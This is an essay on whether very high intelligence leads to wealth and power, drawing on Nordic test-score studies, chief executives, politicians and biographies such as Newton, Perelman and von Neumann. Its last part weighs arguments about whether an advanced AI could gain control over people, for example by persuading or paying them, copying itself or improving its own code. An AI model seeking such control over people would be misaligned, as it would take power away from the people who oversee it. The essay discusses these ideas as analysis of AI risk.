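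But the ceiling probably hides only a small difference. Suppose a fifth of the men in each of two income groups score 9, and the men with that score in the richer group are half an SD more able than those in the other. The ceiling would then hide a difference of only 0.1 SD between the groups' averages. That could turn a slight fall into a slight rise, but not a steep one.

Finland provides a better check, because its military uses a similar test and the same nine-point scale. Terviö's *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023) compared Finnish men's scores with their earnings between the ages of 35 and 45. Below the top tenth of earners, the Finnish results closely resemble the Swedish ones. Within the top tenth, ability in Finland rises at an increasing rate instead of levelling off. Finer scores without the nine-point ceiling gave almost the same curve.

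In Finland, the proportion of men with the top score rises to 29% among the top 1% of earners, while in Sweden it falls steeply above the 97th percentile of earnings. A ceiling on test scores cannot explain the fall in Sweden, because it doesn't stop anyone from getting the top score of 9.

Terviö's paper was a first draft, but a larger study with Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found the same pattern among more than 350,000 men each in Finland and Norway. The top 1% of earners scored one standard deviation higher than men with median earnings, according to the study's summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). Some high-scoring men earned very little, but hardly any of the top earners had very low scores.

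Nobody has explained why Sweden is different. Terviö suggests that the countries may define earnings differently, or that Swedish men who later became rich took the test less seriously. Persistent Ruminator's *IQ & Income* proposes that high ability takes time to raise wages, since the link between wages and ability in the Swedish data is stronger 20 years into a career than 10 years in. This may be part of the answer, but Terviö deliberately used the same age range as the Swedish study.

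The plateau is therefore doubtful as a general rule. The Nordic findings are much more consistent on how able top earners are. In Finland, where ability keeps rising with income, the top 1% of earners are on average only at the 80th percentile of ability. They are clearly able, but few are geniuses.

### Chief executives

A high income does not always bring power over other people, so it is useful to look at people who run companies. *Are CEOs born leaders?*, by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, uses Swedish military records of 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom were chief executives at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median chief executive of a company with more than about $1.3 billion in assets had a higher cognitive score than 83% of men.

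The median head of a large company stood out more in personality. Army psychologists had interviewed each man and rated qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. The median head scored above 92% of men on this rating and was taller than 74% of them.

Adams and colleagues then worked out how much each trait contributed to a man's chance of becoming a chief executive. Personality had a weight of 58%, cognitive ability 31% and height 12%. One centimetre of height counted about as much as 0.9 IQ points. Cognitive ability thus counted for more than height among Swedish chief executives, whereas Patel suspected that extreme power may correlate less with skill at abstract problems than with height.

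On the three traits combined, the median head of a large company was in the top 5%. But men who worked in management, had a better combination and never ran a large company during those seven years outnumbered the heads of large companies by more than 100 to one. Lack of interest cannot explain all of these cases, because the men had chosen careers that could lead to the top job.

The three traits also explain little of what chief executives earn. Heads of large companies earned about 12 times as much as the general population, and Adams and colleagues attribute only a tenth of this premium to the traits. Men who ran family companies as founders or heirs scored about half an SD lower in cognitive ability than the chief executives of other companies.

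### Politicians

*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) found that, across six elections in Sweden, mayors scored 0.68 SD above the average man on the military's cognitive test and members of parliament about 0.84 SD above. Men who stood for a local council and lost scored lower than those who won, and the winners scored lower than mayors. Economists have often expected the opposite, that able people would avoid politics because they can earn more elsewhere.

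The 2011 scores allow a comparison with other occupations. On the same 1-to-9 scale, the average man scores a little over 5 on both tests.

| Men in Sweden, 2011 | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Local councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
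| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |

Occupations with higher cognitive scores do not always hold more power. Doctors and academic economists score highest but command far fewer people and less money than the head of a large company. Mayors score slightly lower than members of parliament, but Swedes commonly regard a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member because municipalities run schools, care for the elderly and spend about a quarter of the country's GDP.

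The leadership scores, which come from the psychologists' interviews, match power somewhat better. But they are not fully independent of the cognitive scores, because the psychologists saw each man's cognitive result before the interview and assessed leadership only in those who had scored at least 5.

Family background explains only a minor part of the difference in cognitive scores between politicians and the population. Well-off parents could give their sons both higher scores and useful connections, so Dal Bó and colleagues compared elected politicians with their own brothers. The gap in scores between them was 70% as large as the gap between politicians and the population. The politicians' fathers also had incomes much like those of other men.

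### Can a leader be too clever?

In 1985 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed that ability might help people up to a point and then make them harder to follow, and he worked out where that point should be. He assumed that people can follow someone up to about 1 SD more intelligent than they are, but not someone further ahead. People more intelligent than the leader, on the other hand, may criticise the leader's ideas and become rivals.

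A leader's influence then depends on the share of the group who are less intelligent but close enough to follow, minus the share who are more intelligent. For a leader *x* SDs above the group's average, this is

influence = [Φ(*x*) − Φ(*x* − 1)] − [1 − Φ(*x*)]

Here Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a normally distributed group that scores below *x*. The results are as follows:

| Leader's position in the group | Can follow | May criticise | Difference |
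|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 34% | 50% | −16% |
| +0.5 SD | 38% | 31% | 7% |
| +1.2 SD | 31% | 12% | 19% |
| +2 SD | 14% | 2% | 11% |
| +3 SD | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |

A leader's influence is greatest when their intelligence is about 1.2 SD above the group's own average, so a team of physicists could follow a more intelligent leader than a team of clerks could.

*Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) tested the theory on 379 middle managers, mostly from seven multinational companies. Subordinates, colleagues and bosses rated how the managers led. Antonakis and colleagues used the likely ability of the people being managed to predict that ratings would peak for managers with an IQ of about 124. Ratings on most measures of good leadership rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell, and the decline was significant by an IQ of 128.

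The theory's precise prediction, made in advance, was close, which counts in its favour. But only 171 of the managers had taken the intelligence test, and if their scores were normally distributed, about ten scored 128 or higher. Antonakis and colleagues also fitted a parabola to the data, and a parabola that rises to a peak must then fall. With so few high scorers, it is hard to tell a real decline from a levelling off.

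The study included only people who were already managers, which may also have affected the result. If companies promote some people for their intelligence and others for their social skills, the cleverest managers may have poorer social skills than equally clever people who are not managers. Antonakis and colleagues controlled for personality, but a questionnaire may not fully capture differences in social skills.

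More importantly, the ratings measure how leaders seemed to others, not how well their teams did. Antonakis and colleagues describe research by Simonton in which brighter American presidents performed better in office but won election by narrower margins. They also quote the psychologist Cecil Gibb's remark that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand". If so, intelligence can help people use power well but make it harder for them to gain power that depends on popularity.

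### Two questions about the same people

More ability continues to help people succeed, yet the most successful people are only fairly able. These findings are compatible because the American and British studies measure how successful able people are, while the Nordic studies measure how able high earners are.

Suppose ability and success correlate at 0.3, within the range that the American and British studies found. If the relationship is a straight line, people who are 3 SD above average on one measure will average 0.9 SD (0.3 × 3) above average on the other. Statisticians call this regression towards the mean. It happens because success also depends on many other things, including personality, family, ambition and luck. Someone at the very top in success has usually had a good share of several of these, and need not be extreme in any one.

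The Swedish chief executives fit this well. The median head of a large company was in the top 0.1% for income, or about +3.1 SD if we convert ranks to the normal curve. His cognitive score was higher than that of 83% of men, or about +0.95 SD. A correlation of 0.31 between income and cognitive score would give that result.

In the same model, people at +3 SD in success average +0.9 SD in ability, but they vary widely. About one in six is below average in ability, and about one in 70 is above +3 SD, which is ten times the proportion in the whole population.

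Regression explains why top earners are not more able than they are, but it doesn't explain the Swedish plateau. With a correlation of 0.3, average ability should rise from about +0.4 SD at the 90th percentile of success to about +0.8 SD in the top 1%. For ability to level off, something has to change near the top. An invented group of 1,100 workers illustrates one possibility:

| | Moderately able | Very able | Share who are very able |
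|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pay | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| High pay | 150 | 45 | 23% |
| Top pay | 50 | 15 | 23% |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 9% |

The very able workers are three times as likely as the others to reach top pay (15% compared with 5%), because ability helps them reach high pay first. Yet people with top pay are no more able than people with high pay. A quarter of those who reach high pay go on to top pay whatever their ability, and which ones do depends on luck or connections.

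Luck could even make ability fall slightly at the very top. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes simulations by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu in which each success made a person more likely to succeed again. When this effect was strong, the most successful people were less skilled on average than those who had done moderately well. Early luck helped highly skilled people little because they succeeded often without it. It helped moderately skilled people more, and there were so many of them that the lucky ones filled most of the top places.

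The simulated curve looks much like the Swedish one, which makes luck a plausible explanation but doesn't prove it. Luck would also have to explain why there is no plateau in Finland and Norway.

### How many geniuses to expect at the top

Very able people may hold few powerful positions even if each of them is much more likely than other people to get one, because there are so few of them. In the data from Adams and colleagues, 17% of the heads of large companies had cognitive scores in the top 4%. Men in that top group were therefore about five times as likely as other men to run a large company, but the other men were 24 times as numerous and so held 83% of the jobs.

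The imbalance is far greater for geniuses. If ability follows the normal curve, about 13.6% of people are between +1 and +2 SD, which is an IQ of 115 to 130. Only one person in about 31,600 is above +4 SD, an IQ of 160. Imagine a country of ten million people in which those above +4 SD are 20 times as likely to reach high office:

| | Between +1 and +2 SD | Above +4 SD |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 1,359,000 | 317 |
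| Chance of reaching high office | 1 in 10,000 | 20 in 10,000 |
| Expected number in high office | 136 | 0.6 |

Among people in high office, the less able group outnumbers the geniuses by more than 200 to 1. The two groups would hold equal numbers of offices only if a genius were about 4,300 times as likely to reach one as a member of the less able group.

The figure of 20 is invented and probably too high. If ability and success are normally distributed and correlate at 0.3, people above +4 SD in ability would be only about ten times as likely as those between +1 and +2 SD to reach +3 SD or more in success. The moderately able would then outnumber the most able at that level of success by more than 400 to 1.

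Seeing no geniuses in high office is therefore only weak evidence that genius doesn't help people get there. In the imaginary country, the chance of finding none is 53% if geniuses have the twentyfold advantage, and 97% if they are no more likely to reach office than the moderately able group.

In this country, 99.8% of geniuses never reach high office, compared with 99.99% of the moderately able. Hardly anyone of any ability reaches high office because there are so few offices, so the figure for geniuses doesn't show a failure of intelligence.

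To find out how much extreme ability helps people gain power, we would need to compare the share of extremely able people who gain it with the share of other people who do. The Swedish scores allow this comparison for the top 4%, but not for a more select group, because the top score group includes everyone above +1.75 SD.

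## What individual lives of genius show

Biographies cover people too exceptional to identify from the Swedish scores, and some are detailed enough to show why extreme ability did or did not bring power. But each covers one person, and legends surround many of the best-known cases.

### Narrow ability: Kim Peek and Garry Kasparov

Kim Peek, the American who inspired the film *Rain Man*, knew about 9,000 books by heart. He read a page in eight to ten seconds and could give directions within any major American city. According to Scientific American's *Inside the Mind of a Savant*, his overall IQ score in 1988 was 87, but his scores on the separate parts of the test ranged from superior to intellectually disabled. The psychological report concluded that the overall score was not a valid description of his ability.

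Peek could not button his clothes or manage daily chores, and he had great difficulty with abstract ideas. When his father asked him in a restaurant to lower his voice, he slid lower in his chair. Narrow ability is clearly the right explanation in Peek's case, because gaining power takes planning and an understanding of what other people mean, and his vast memory did not make up for his difficulties with these. He did gain some influence with help. After the film came out, he and his father spoke about disability to more than 2.6 million people.

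Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion from 1985 to 2000, is a less clear example. Nobody has produced a test to support the IQ of 190 that celebrity websites give him. In 1987 the German magazine Der Spiegel sent a team to Baku to test him. He scored 135 on a set of tests compiled by Hans Eysenck and 123 on Raven's matrices, according to the psychologist Russell Warne in *What Is Garry Kasparov's IQ*, published by a company that sells IQ tests. *Prodigious* (Keene, 1988), a chess column from the time, confirms that the magazine published results, and it reprints some of the questions Kasparov got wrong.

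Kasparov's most extreme result was on a memory test, in which he correctly recalled 117 of 120 pieces after brief looks at five chess positions. Strong players owe much of this skill to practice, and they lose most of their advantage when the pieces are placed at random. About 1% of people, or tens of millions worldwide, would match or exceed his IQ score of 135. He was therefore well above average in general ability, but exceptional mainly in chess.

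After retiring from competitive chess in 2005, Kasparov helped build a political coalition against Vladimir Putin, which chose him as its presidential candidate in 2007. The Moscow Times' *Kasparov Won't Run For Kremlin* explains that an independent candidate had to hold a formal meeting of at least 500 supporters, and that his supporters could not find a hall to rent in Moscow. According to the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, they suspected the government of pressuring the hall owners, which the authorities denied. Kasparov left Russia in 2013. In December 2025 a Moscow court ordered his arrest in his absence for "justifying terrorism", according to Euronews' *Mais uma ação contra Kasparov* (2026).

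Kasparov's opponents controlled the police, the courts and the rules of the election, and other opposition politicians with much more political experience also failed, so his failure does not show that he was bad at politics. His 2014 campaign to become president of the world chess federation is a better test, because he was a celebrity there and delegates could vote against the incumbent. He lost by 110 votes to 61, as Vitouch's *Der Ernst des Spiels* describes. The election did not depend on skill at chess, and the incumbent had had almost twenty years in office to win the delegates' support.

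### No wish for power: Grigori Perelman and William James Sidis

Grigori Perelman's ability is beyond doubt. He got a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 1982. In 2002 and 2003 he posted online a proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes that had been open for about a century. Other mathematicians took roughly three years to check it.

Perelman then turned down almost everything the proof could have brought him. He resigned from his research institute in Saint Petersburg in 2005, declined the Fields Medal (the most famous prize in mathematics) in 2006, and refused a $1 million prize in 2010. He considered the last award unfair because the American mathematician Richard Hamilton, whose methods he had built on, deserved as much credit. He had also turned down jobs at leading American universities in the 1990s.

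We can't tell whether Perelman would have been good at using money or authority, since he did not try. His case shows only that someone can have extraordinary ability without wanting to turn it into power. Albert Einstein made a similar choice in 1952 when he declined Israel's offer of its presidency, saying he lacked the natural aptitude and the experience to deal with people in an official role.

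William James Sidis entered Harvard in 1909, at the age of 11, and soon lectured its mathematical club on four-dimensional bodies. Norbert Wiener, another child prodigy at Harvard who later founded cybernetics, thought that anyone in their first two years of graduate study could have been proud of the lecture. This was astonishing for a child, but it is not evidence that Sidis would have stood out among adult mathematicians. He graduated at 16 with a mix of As, Bs and Cs.

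Sidis told reporters after graduating that he wanted to live in seclusion. He taught mathematics in Texas for less than a year, until his employer asked him to go, and left law school without a degree. In 1919 police arrested him at a socialist parade in Boston, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. His father arranged for him to stay out of prison, but his parents then kept him in their sanatorium for a year and threatened to send him to an asylum. He later took jobs operating adding machines, collected streetcar transfers, and wrote books under pseudonyms. He died in 1944 at the age of 46.

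A lack of ambition explains part of this. But Sidis did want to be left alone, and he could not get that. In 1937 The New Yorker described his lonely life in a rented room. He sued for invasion of privacy and lost, because the court considered him a public figure. His frightening start to adult life, his having few allies, and his inescapable fame are also part of the explanation.

### Invented and estimated IQs

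Sidis's supposed IQ of 250 to 300 comes from his sister, who said that a psychologist had tested him a few years before he died. No record of such a test exists. He did take a civil service exam in 1933 and came 254th, which he called "not so encouraging" in a letter. His sister may have mistaken this rank for an IQ. On the modern scale, an IQ of 250 would be ten standard deviations above average, which fewer than one person in 10²³ would reach under a normal distribution.

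Some high IQ scores come from an older definition of IQ. Psychologists used to divide a child's "mental age" by the child's real age and multiply by 100, so a six-year-old who did as well as an average twelve-year-old had an IQ of 200. Such a score means that a child is far ahead for their age, but other children can later close some of the gap. The formula makes no sense for adults, because a forty-year-old with an IQ of 200 would have to perform like an average eighty-year-old.

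The best-known IQs of historical figures come from the psychologist Catharine Cox, who worked with Lewis Terman. In 1926 she published estimates for 301 eminent people born between 1450 and 1850, none of whom had taken an intelligence test. Cox and other raters read what biographers had recorded about each person's early life, such as when they learned to read or what they wrote at school, and used it to estimate one IQ for childhood and another for youth.

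These estimates depend heavily on how much evidence survived. Educated parents who expected great things of a son often kept his letters and early poems, while poorer parents seldom did. Michael Faraday, a blacksmith's son who became one of the greatest experimental scientists, was given an estimate of about 105 for childhood and 150 for youth, though his intelligence surely did not rise by 45 points. Cox noticed that people with fuller records tended to get higher estimates and raised the numbers to allow for missing evidence, but no correction can recover the missing facts.

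The raters also knew that everyone on the list had become famous, and often knew what for, so a clever remark by the young Goethe could look like an early sign of genius. Using the estimates to show that great achievement requires a high IQ is therefore circular, because the estimates are partly based on the achievement.

IQ claims about politicians can be even less reliable. An email that spread in 2001 listed the IQs of American presidents, with 182 for Bill Clinton and 91 for George W. Bush. Both the numbers and the institute that had supposedly calculated them were made up. For most of the people in the rest of this section, the best evidence of ability is their work.

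### Lack of a business partner: Richard Trevithick

Patel used Richard Trevithick as an example of an inventor who gained little from his own invention. Trevithick built some of the first successful high-pressure steam engines, which were small enough to put on wheels, whereas James Watt's low-pressure engines had to be very large to produce much power. In 1804 one of Trevithick's engines pulled ten tons of iron and about seventy men along nearly ten miles of track in Wales, the first time a steam locomotive had hauled a load on rails.

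The locomotive was so heavy that it kept breaking the track, and its owner soon put it to other work. Trevithick next worked on a tunnel under the Thames, but the tunnel flooded. He then ran a passenger locomotive in a circle in London as a paid attraction, which made little money. He went bankrupt in 1811 after starting a business with a partner. He sailed to Peru in 1816 to install engines in silver mines, but war broke up the project, and he returned in 1827 with almost nothing. Parliament did not grant his request for a reward. When he died in 1833, his fellow workers paid for his funeral.

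Watt had no great talent for business either. He once wrote that he would rather face a loaded cannon than settle an account. But he had a partner, Matthew Boulton, a wealthy manufacturer with political connections. In 1775 they persuaded Parliament to extend Watt's patent until 1800. They took people who copied the engine to court, and Watt died rich.

The comparison supports but does not prove the view that Trevithick lacked the right ally. He had backers, including a cousin who shared his main patent and a scientist who became a member of Parliament. He also tended to start a new project before the last one had made money. With a partner like Boulton to manage him, he might have become rich, but he might also have quarrelled with Boulton and still gone to Peru.

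### Misjudgement: Isaac Newton and the South Sea Bubble

After losing a fortune in 1720, Isaac Newton supposedly remarked that he could work out how the planets move but not how madly people behave. Odlyzko (2020), in *Isaac Newton and the perils of the financial South Sea*, reconstructed how he lost the money from his surviving instructions to his broker and other financial records.

The South Sea Company had long been a fairly dull business that passed on government payments to its investors. In 1720 it took over most of Britain's national debt, and its managers tried to push up the share price. A newspaper article argued that the more new investors paid for their shares, the better it would be for everyone. Odlyzko explains the trick with an example. Suppose a company has $100,000 and 500 shares, so that each share is worth $200:

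| Price of 2,000 new shares | Company's money afterwards | Value of each share |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | $900,000 | $360 |
| $600 | $1,300,000 | $520 |

The original owners gain more at the higher price because the new investors pay $600 for something worth $520, not because the company has earned anything.

Newton owned South Sea shares before the bubble and sold all or nearly all of them in April 1720, at a profit of about £20,000. Critics had begun publishing refutations of the article that month, and Newton may have read them or seen the fallacy for himself. But the price kept climbing, and in June he bought back in near the top, eventually investing almost everything he had. The price collapsed in September.

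Newton had a little over £30,000 before the South Sea bubble, about £20,000 by the middle of 1721, and about £30,000 again when he died in 1727. The bubble did not ruin him, although some versions of the story claim it did. If he had stayed out of the stock after April 1720, he would have had more than £50,000. A pound then was worth very roughly a thousand today, so the mistake cost him the equivalent of about £30 million.

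Newton knew finance well, although people often tell this story as one about a scientist who did not understand money. He had been in charge of the Royal Mint for over twenty years, had written an influential report on the currency, and made his own investment decisions. He had also sat in Parliament and was president of the Royal Society, which made him one of the more powerful scientists in history. Despite this experience, he was not far ahead of other people in finance.

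Better reasoning might not have helped Newton much. Newton and the Mint's *Newton and the South Sea Bubble* points out that there was not yet a solid body of financial theory to draw on. Odlyzko adds that investors had little to go on except rumours of flourishing trade, and estimates that 80% to 90% of British investors put money into the scheme. Even the Bank of England, which had tried to stop it, eventually joined in. The bookseller Thomas Guy sold his shares at almost the same time as Newton, but stayed out and used the profits to found Guy's Hospital. Staying out while other people seemed to be getting richer did not require Guy to be a better mathematician than Newton.

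### Geniuses with influence: John von Neumann and Chaim Weizmann

The mathematician John von Neumann is probably the best example of extraordinary ability bringing real influence. No reliable IQ score exists for him, but he made major contributions to pure mathematics, quantum theory, game theory and the design of computers. Outstanding colleagues described him as much faster than they were. He also worked extremely hard, often writing at home at night or at dawn before a long day at the office.

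During the Second World War, von Neumann helped design the explosive charges that compressed the plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb. In 1953 and 1954 he chaired a committee that urged the US Air Force to speed up its work on long-range nuclear missiles, and the government did so. President Eisenhower appointed him to the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the country's nuclear programme, and he took up the post in 1955. He died of cancer two years later.

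Von Neumann's ability clearly helped, since officials kept asking for his advice on problems that few others could solve, but they did not always take it. In 1945 he served on the committee that considered which Japanese cities to bomb. He favoured Kyoto, but the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, ruled it out. He also argued for a preventive war against the Soviet Union, but no president started one. His influence was greatest on technical questions, and elected leaders and their ministers could ignore his advice when it conflicted with their own judgement.

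Chaim Weizmann, a chemist at the University of Manchester, went further and became a head of state. During the First World War, Britain was short of the acetone needed to make explosives for shells. Weizmann had found a bacterium that produced acetone from starch, and the government used his process on a large scale. In 1917 Britain issued the Balfour Declaration, which supported a national home for the Jewish people in Palestine, and in 1949 Weizmann became the first president of Israel.

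David Lloyd George, the prime minister in 1917, later wrote that the declaration was a reward for the acetone. Weizmann rejected this story as too simple. He had first discussed Zionism with Arthur Balfour in 1906, before the war, and he spent years winning over politicians and newspaper editors. The British cabinet also had its own reasons, including the hope of gaining Jewish support abroad for the war. Chemistry gave Weizmann a reason to be in London and a reputation among ministers, but he needed a talent for persuasion to use them. When he later became president of Israel, the post was largely ceremonial, and the prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, had most of the power.

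### From science to office and wealth: Angela Merkel and Jim Simons

Angela Merkel, by contrast, held a great deal of power as chancellor of Germany from 2005 to 2021. She had earned a doctorate in quantum chemistry in 1986 and worked as a researcher in East Berlin. This is good evidence of high ability but not of genius, since she was not known for any major discovery and nobody has published an IQ score for her.

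Merkel's career also depended on events outside her control. If the Berlin Wall had not fallen in 1989, a scientist who was not a member of the ruling party would have had little chance of high office. She joined a new political party within weeks, was a spokeswoman for East Germany's last government, and became a minister in 1991 because Chancellor Helmut Kohl wanted a woman from the east in his cabinet. In 1999, when Kohl was in trouble over secret donations, she publicly urged their party to move on without him, and a few months later she became its leader. Other people had the same opportunities in 1990, so her political judgement must have mattered, but we cannot tell how much of it came from the abilities that made her a good scientist.

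The mathematician Jim Simons turned his ability into money more directly. He did important work in geometry, some of which physicists still use, and won a leading prize for it in 1976. He left his university two years later to trade currencies and other assets. At first he relied partly on his own judgement, and his results were very uneven. He then hired mathematicians and computer scientists to search for patterns in past prices, and his firm, Renaissance Technologies, became one of the most profitable in history. He was worth about $31 billion when he died in 2024.

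Newton and Simons were both great mathematicians, but Newton bet nearly everything once, while Simons's firm made many bets. Robert Mercer, who later helped to run the firm, reportedly said that it was right only about 50.75% of the time. At even odds, that is hardly better than a coin toss on a single bet, but it gives about a 93% chance of making a profit over 10,000 independent bets of the same size. Simons had data, computers and fast markets that did not exist in 1720, so his success does not show that he was a better thinker than Newton.

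Wealth gave Simons influence, mostly through large gifts to science, education and political campaigns. He had less influence earlier in life. When he publicly opposed the Vietnam War as a codebreaker in the 1960s, his employer dismissed him.

### What anecdotes can prove

A single life can refute a claim about what always or never happens. Perelman's life refutes the claim that extraordinary ability guarantees power, Peek's that one extraordinary ability makes up for the lack of others, and von Neumann's that geniuses never have influence. But few people make such sweeping claims. The more interesting question is how much ability improves someone's chances of success, and to answer it we would need to know how many equally able people did not become famous for either success or failure.

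People are also more likely to remember someone as a genius if they failed. A prodigy who ends up operating an adding machine makes a good story, while one who becomes a successful banker is remembered as a banker. Suppose that half of 1,000 prodigies gain a fair amount of power, and that journalists cover one in ten of those who don't but only one in fifty of those who do. There will then be 50 stories about failure and 10 about success, and a reader who relied on them would conclude that five in six prodigies fail.

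The number of people who tried also matters. If 200 of the 1,000 prodigies seek power and 40 of them get it, the success rate is 4% among all the prodigies but 20% among those who tried. Perelman belongs only in the first calculation. Even the 20% would mean little unless compared with the success rate of less able people who tried just as hard.

Explanations of a single life are easy to fit to its outcome. Biographers can describe the same stubbornness as determination if the person succeeds and as poor judgement if they fail. If Simons had gone bankrupt in his first years as a trader, people might have cited him, like Newton, as a mathematician who should have kept away from markets.

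Biographies are more useful for identifying what keeps able people from succeeding, because they let us compare cases where ability is nearly the same. Kasparov had the same mind when he dominated world chess as when he lost elections, so his different results must come from what each contest required and who controlled it. Watt and Trevithick both worked on steam engines, but only Watt, who had the better partner, died rich. To learn how often such obstacles stop able people, researchers have to choose their subjects before anyone knows how their lives will turn out, as Terman did with schoolchildren.

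## Whether human genius tells us how powerful AI would be

Some very able people have gained great power, but most have not, and no genius has ever outwitted the whole world. The argument from genius uses this record to predict what an advanced AI could do:

1. The most intelligent people do not control everyone else.
2. An advanced AI would differ from ordinary people in much the same way as the most intelligent people do.
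3. An advanced AI would therefore not control everyone else.

Many people who worry about AI make the opposite inference. *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* summarizes their argument, which includes the step that AI systems would have better access to power and resources than people because they would be far more intelligent. Anyone who takes that step needs to explain why geniuses have not gained the same advantage over other people.

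The first premise is true, but the argument depends on why. Geniuses are so rare that few would hold power even if genius helped a great deal. Some never wanted power. Those who did each had one brain, a few decades to use it, and rivals who were nearly as able. These obstacles might not apply to a machine. But Patel suspects that skill at abstract problems does little to win people's support. If the same is true of reasoning in general, a machine that reasoned better than anyone would face that obstacle too. The first premise doesn't show which explanation matters more, so the argument depends mostly on the second premise.

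### Cats and emus

In a 2016 talk called *The Idea That Eats Smart People*, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave several examples of intelligence not being enough to get what one wants. In one, Stephen Hawking wants to get his cat into a carrier. He may understand cats very well, but if the cat refuses, he can't do anything. Cegłowski chose Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, because an AI would also start without a body and would have to talk people into doing what it wanted. Einstein could have picked the cat up, but he would have been using his strength rather than his knowledge of physics.

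The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, replied point by point in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). MIRI argues that people are much easier to influence than cats because they understand language, act on abstract reasons and accept payment. An AI could get a cat into a carrier by hiring someone online to put it there.

Hawking could also have asked an assistant for help, so the example shows that intelligence needs cooperation, which a mind without a working body may still be able to get. But his assistants would have helped because they were paid or liked him, and he wouldn't have needed to outwit them. An AI would also have to offer people something, and they could still refuse.

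Cegłowski's next example is the "Emu War" of the 1930s, when Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to cull emus that were damaging farms. The birds scattered, and the soldiers gave up. MIRI replies that repeated contests favour the side that learns faster. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, for example, and now use traps, poison and birth control.

Rats are still common, however, so even a huge advantage in intelligence has not given people complete control over them. But Australia never put much effort into fighting emus, and it lost little by failing. The emu example is also a poor model of how people would respond to a dangerous AI, because people might be able to study the AI's plans, cut off its supplies and recruit others to defend them, none of which emus could do against the army.

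Cegłowski also argues that nobody can keep becoming a better neurosurgeon by finding the part of their brain that is good at neurosurgery and operating on it. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang, quoted in The Intrinsic Perspective, similarly argues that people with IQs of 130 or 160 have not been able to raise anyone's IQ from 70 to 100, which ought to be easier than creating a superhuman mind.

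In both cases, the obstacle is that people can't rewrite brains, which also prevents a "teaching explosion". MIRI points out that if an AI found a faster way to do its calculations, it could install the change and restart, though this does not show how many such improvements exist.

### How far apart are people?

The second premise treats an advanced AI as one more very clever person. Yudkowsky's diagram suggests why this may be wrong, since it places all humans close together on a much longer line. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern notes that most people can repeat between three and seven digits backwards after hearing them, while a cheap computer could manage millions. Gwern argues that people differ very little in absolute terms, yet these small differences help determine who does important research or becomes rich.

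Small advantages can also add up. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen at his peak with Komodo, a leading chess program in 2016. Their ratings imply that Komodo would win about 94% of games, if we ignore draws. Its chance of winning a majority of five games would be about 99.8%.

The chess example assumes that the loser has to keep playing by the same rules. People who kept losing to an AI in business could change the law, cancel its contracts or switch it off, if they noticed in time and still had the power to. The comparison of digit spans shows that people are close together on that task, but not that they are close together in general, because there is no agreed unit for measuring differences in intelligence.

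Gwern also compares neuron counts. A fly has about 250,000 neurons, a mouse 71 million, a cat 760 million and a human 86 billion. A mouse doesn't seem 284 times as intelligent as a fly, so Gwern concludes that each extra neuron adds less intelligence than the one before. Despite these diminishing returns, humans have transformed the planet with about 113 times as many neurons as a cat.

Neuron count alone is an unreliable guide to power. Elephants have about 267 billion neurons, three times as many as people have, but they have not transformed the world as people have. Gwern thinks their large bodies use many of those neurons.

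We therefore have no good reason to assume that an AI's abilities would stay within the human range or just above it, so the second premise fails as a general claim. An AI might still not be powerful, but we can't settle that from the careers of geniuses. We need to look at how an AI would differ from them.

### Copying a mind

Cegłowski objects that a lone genius can't do much, because most of what we call intelligence is spread across a whole civilisation. MIRI answers that a data centre could hold many Einsteins instead of one colossal one. Each "blade", a thin computer that slots into a rack, could run its own Einstein, so a single rack could hold whole villages of them.

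Copying trained software saves a lot of time. Gwern points out that producing a human Go champion takes millions of children who try the game and at least 15 years of training, whereas anyone with the program AlphaZero can copy it to another computer. Cegłowski notes that intelligent creatures need a long childhood, but software needs only one, however many copies are made. Training can also cover more than a lifetime of experience. MIRI estimates that a year of records from Britain's National Health Service would contain as many patient visits as one doctor could handle in about fifty thousand years. But the records would not show what would have happened under other treatments, so reading them is not the same as fifty thousand years of practice.

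Large teams of copies now exist. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. Its agents proved that a flow can start out smooth and still reach unlimited speed within a finite time. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages, or roughly three per agent per hour. Another model then spent 17 hours writing the proof in Lean so that a computer could check it. Together the agents worked 880,000 hours, about as many as 440 people work in a year.

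Anthropic announced in August 2026 that a smaller team of agents had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had made progress. According to the hypothesis, the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, an infinite set of points, all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for about 41.6% of them, and Claude raised the figure to 67.25%. Claude used about sixty copies of itself, according to Centrum.cz's *AI se pustila do řešení Riemannovy hypotézy*. Two developed the main ideas, 13 gave them suggestions, 13 checked results, and two helped write the paper. The other 30 explored approaches that failed.

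The head of a human laboratory would struggle to find thirty first-rate mathematicians willing to do this last job. They would have careers to think about, and most would want to work on their own ideas. Being able to waste that much talent on such a job may be as important an advantage as having the talent.

### When copies make the same mistake

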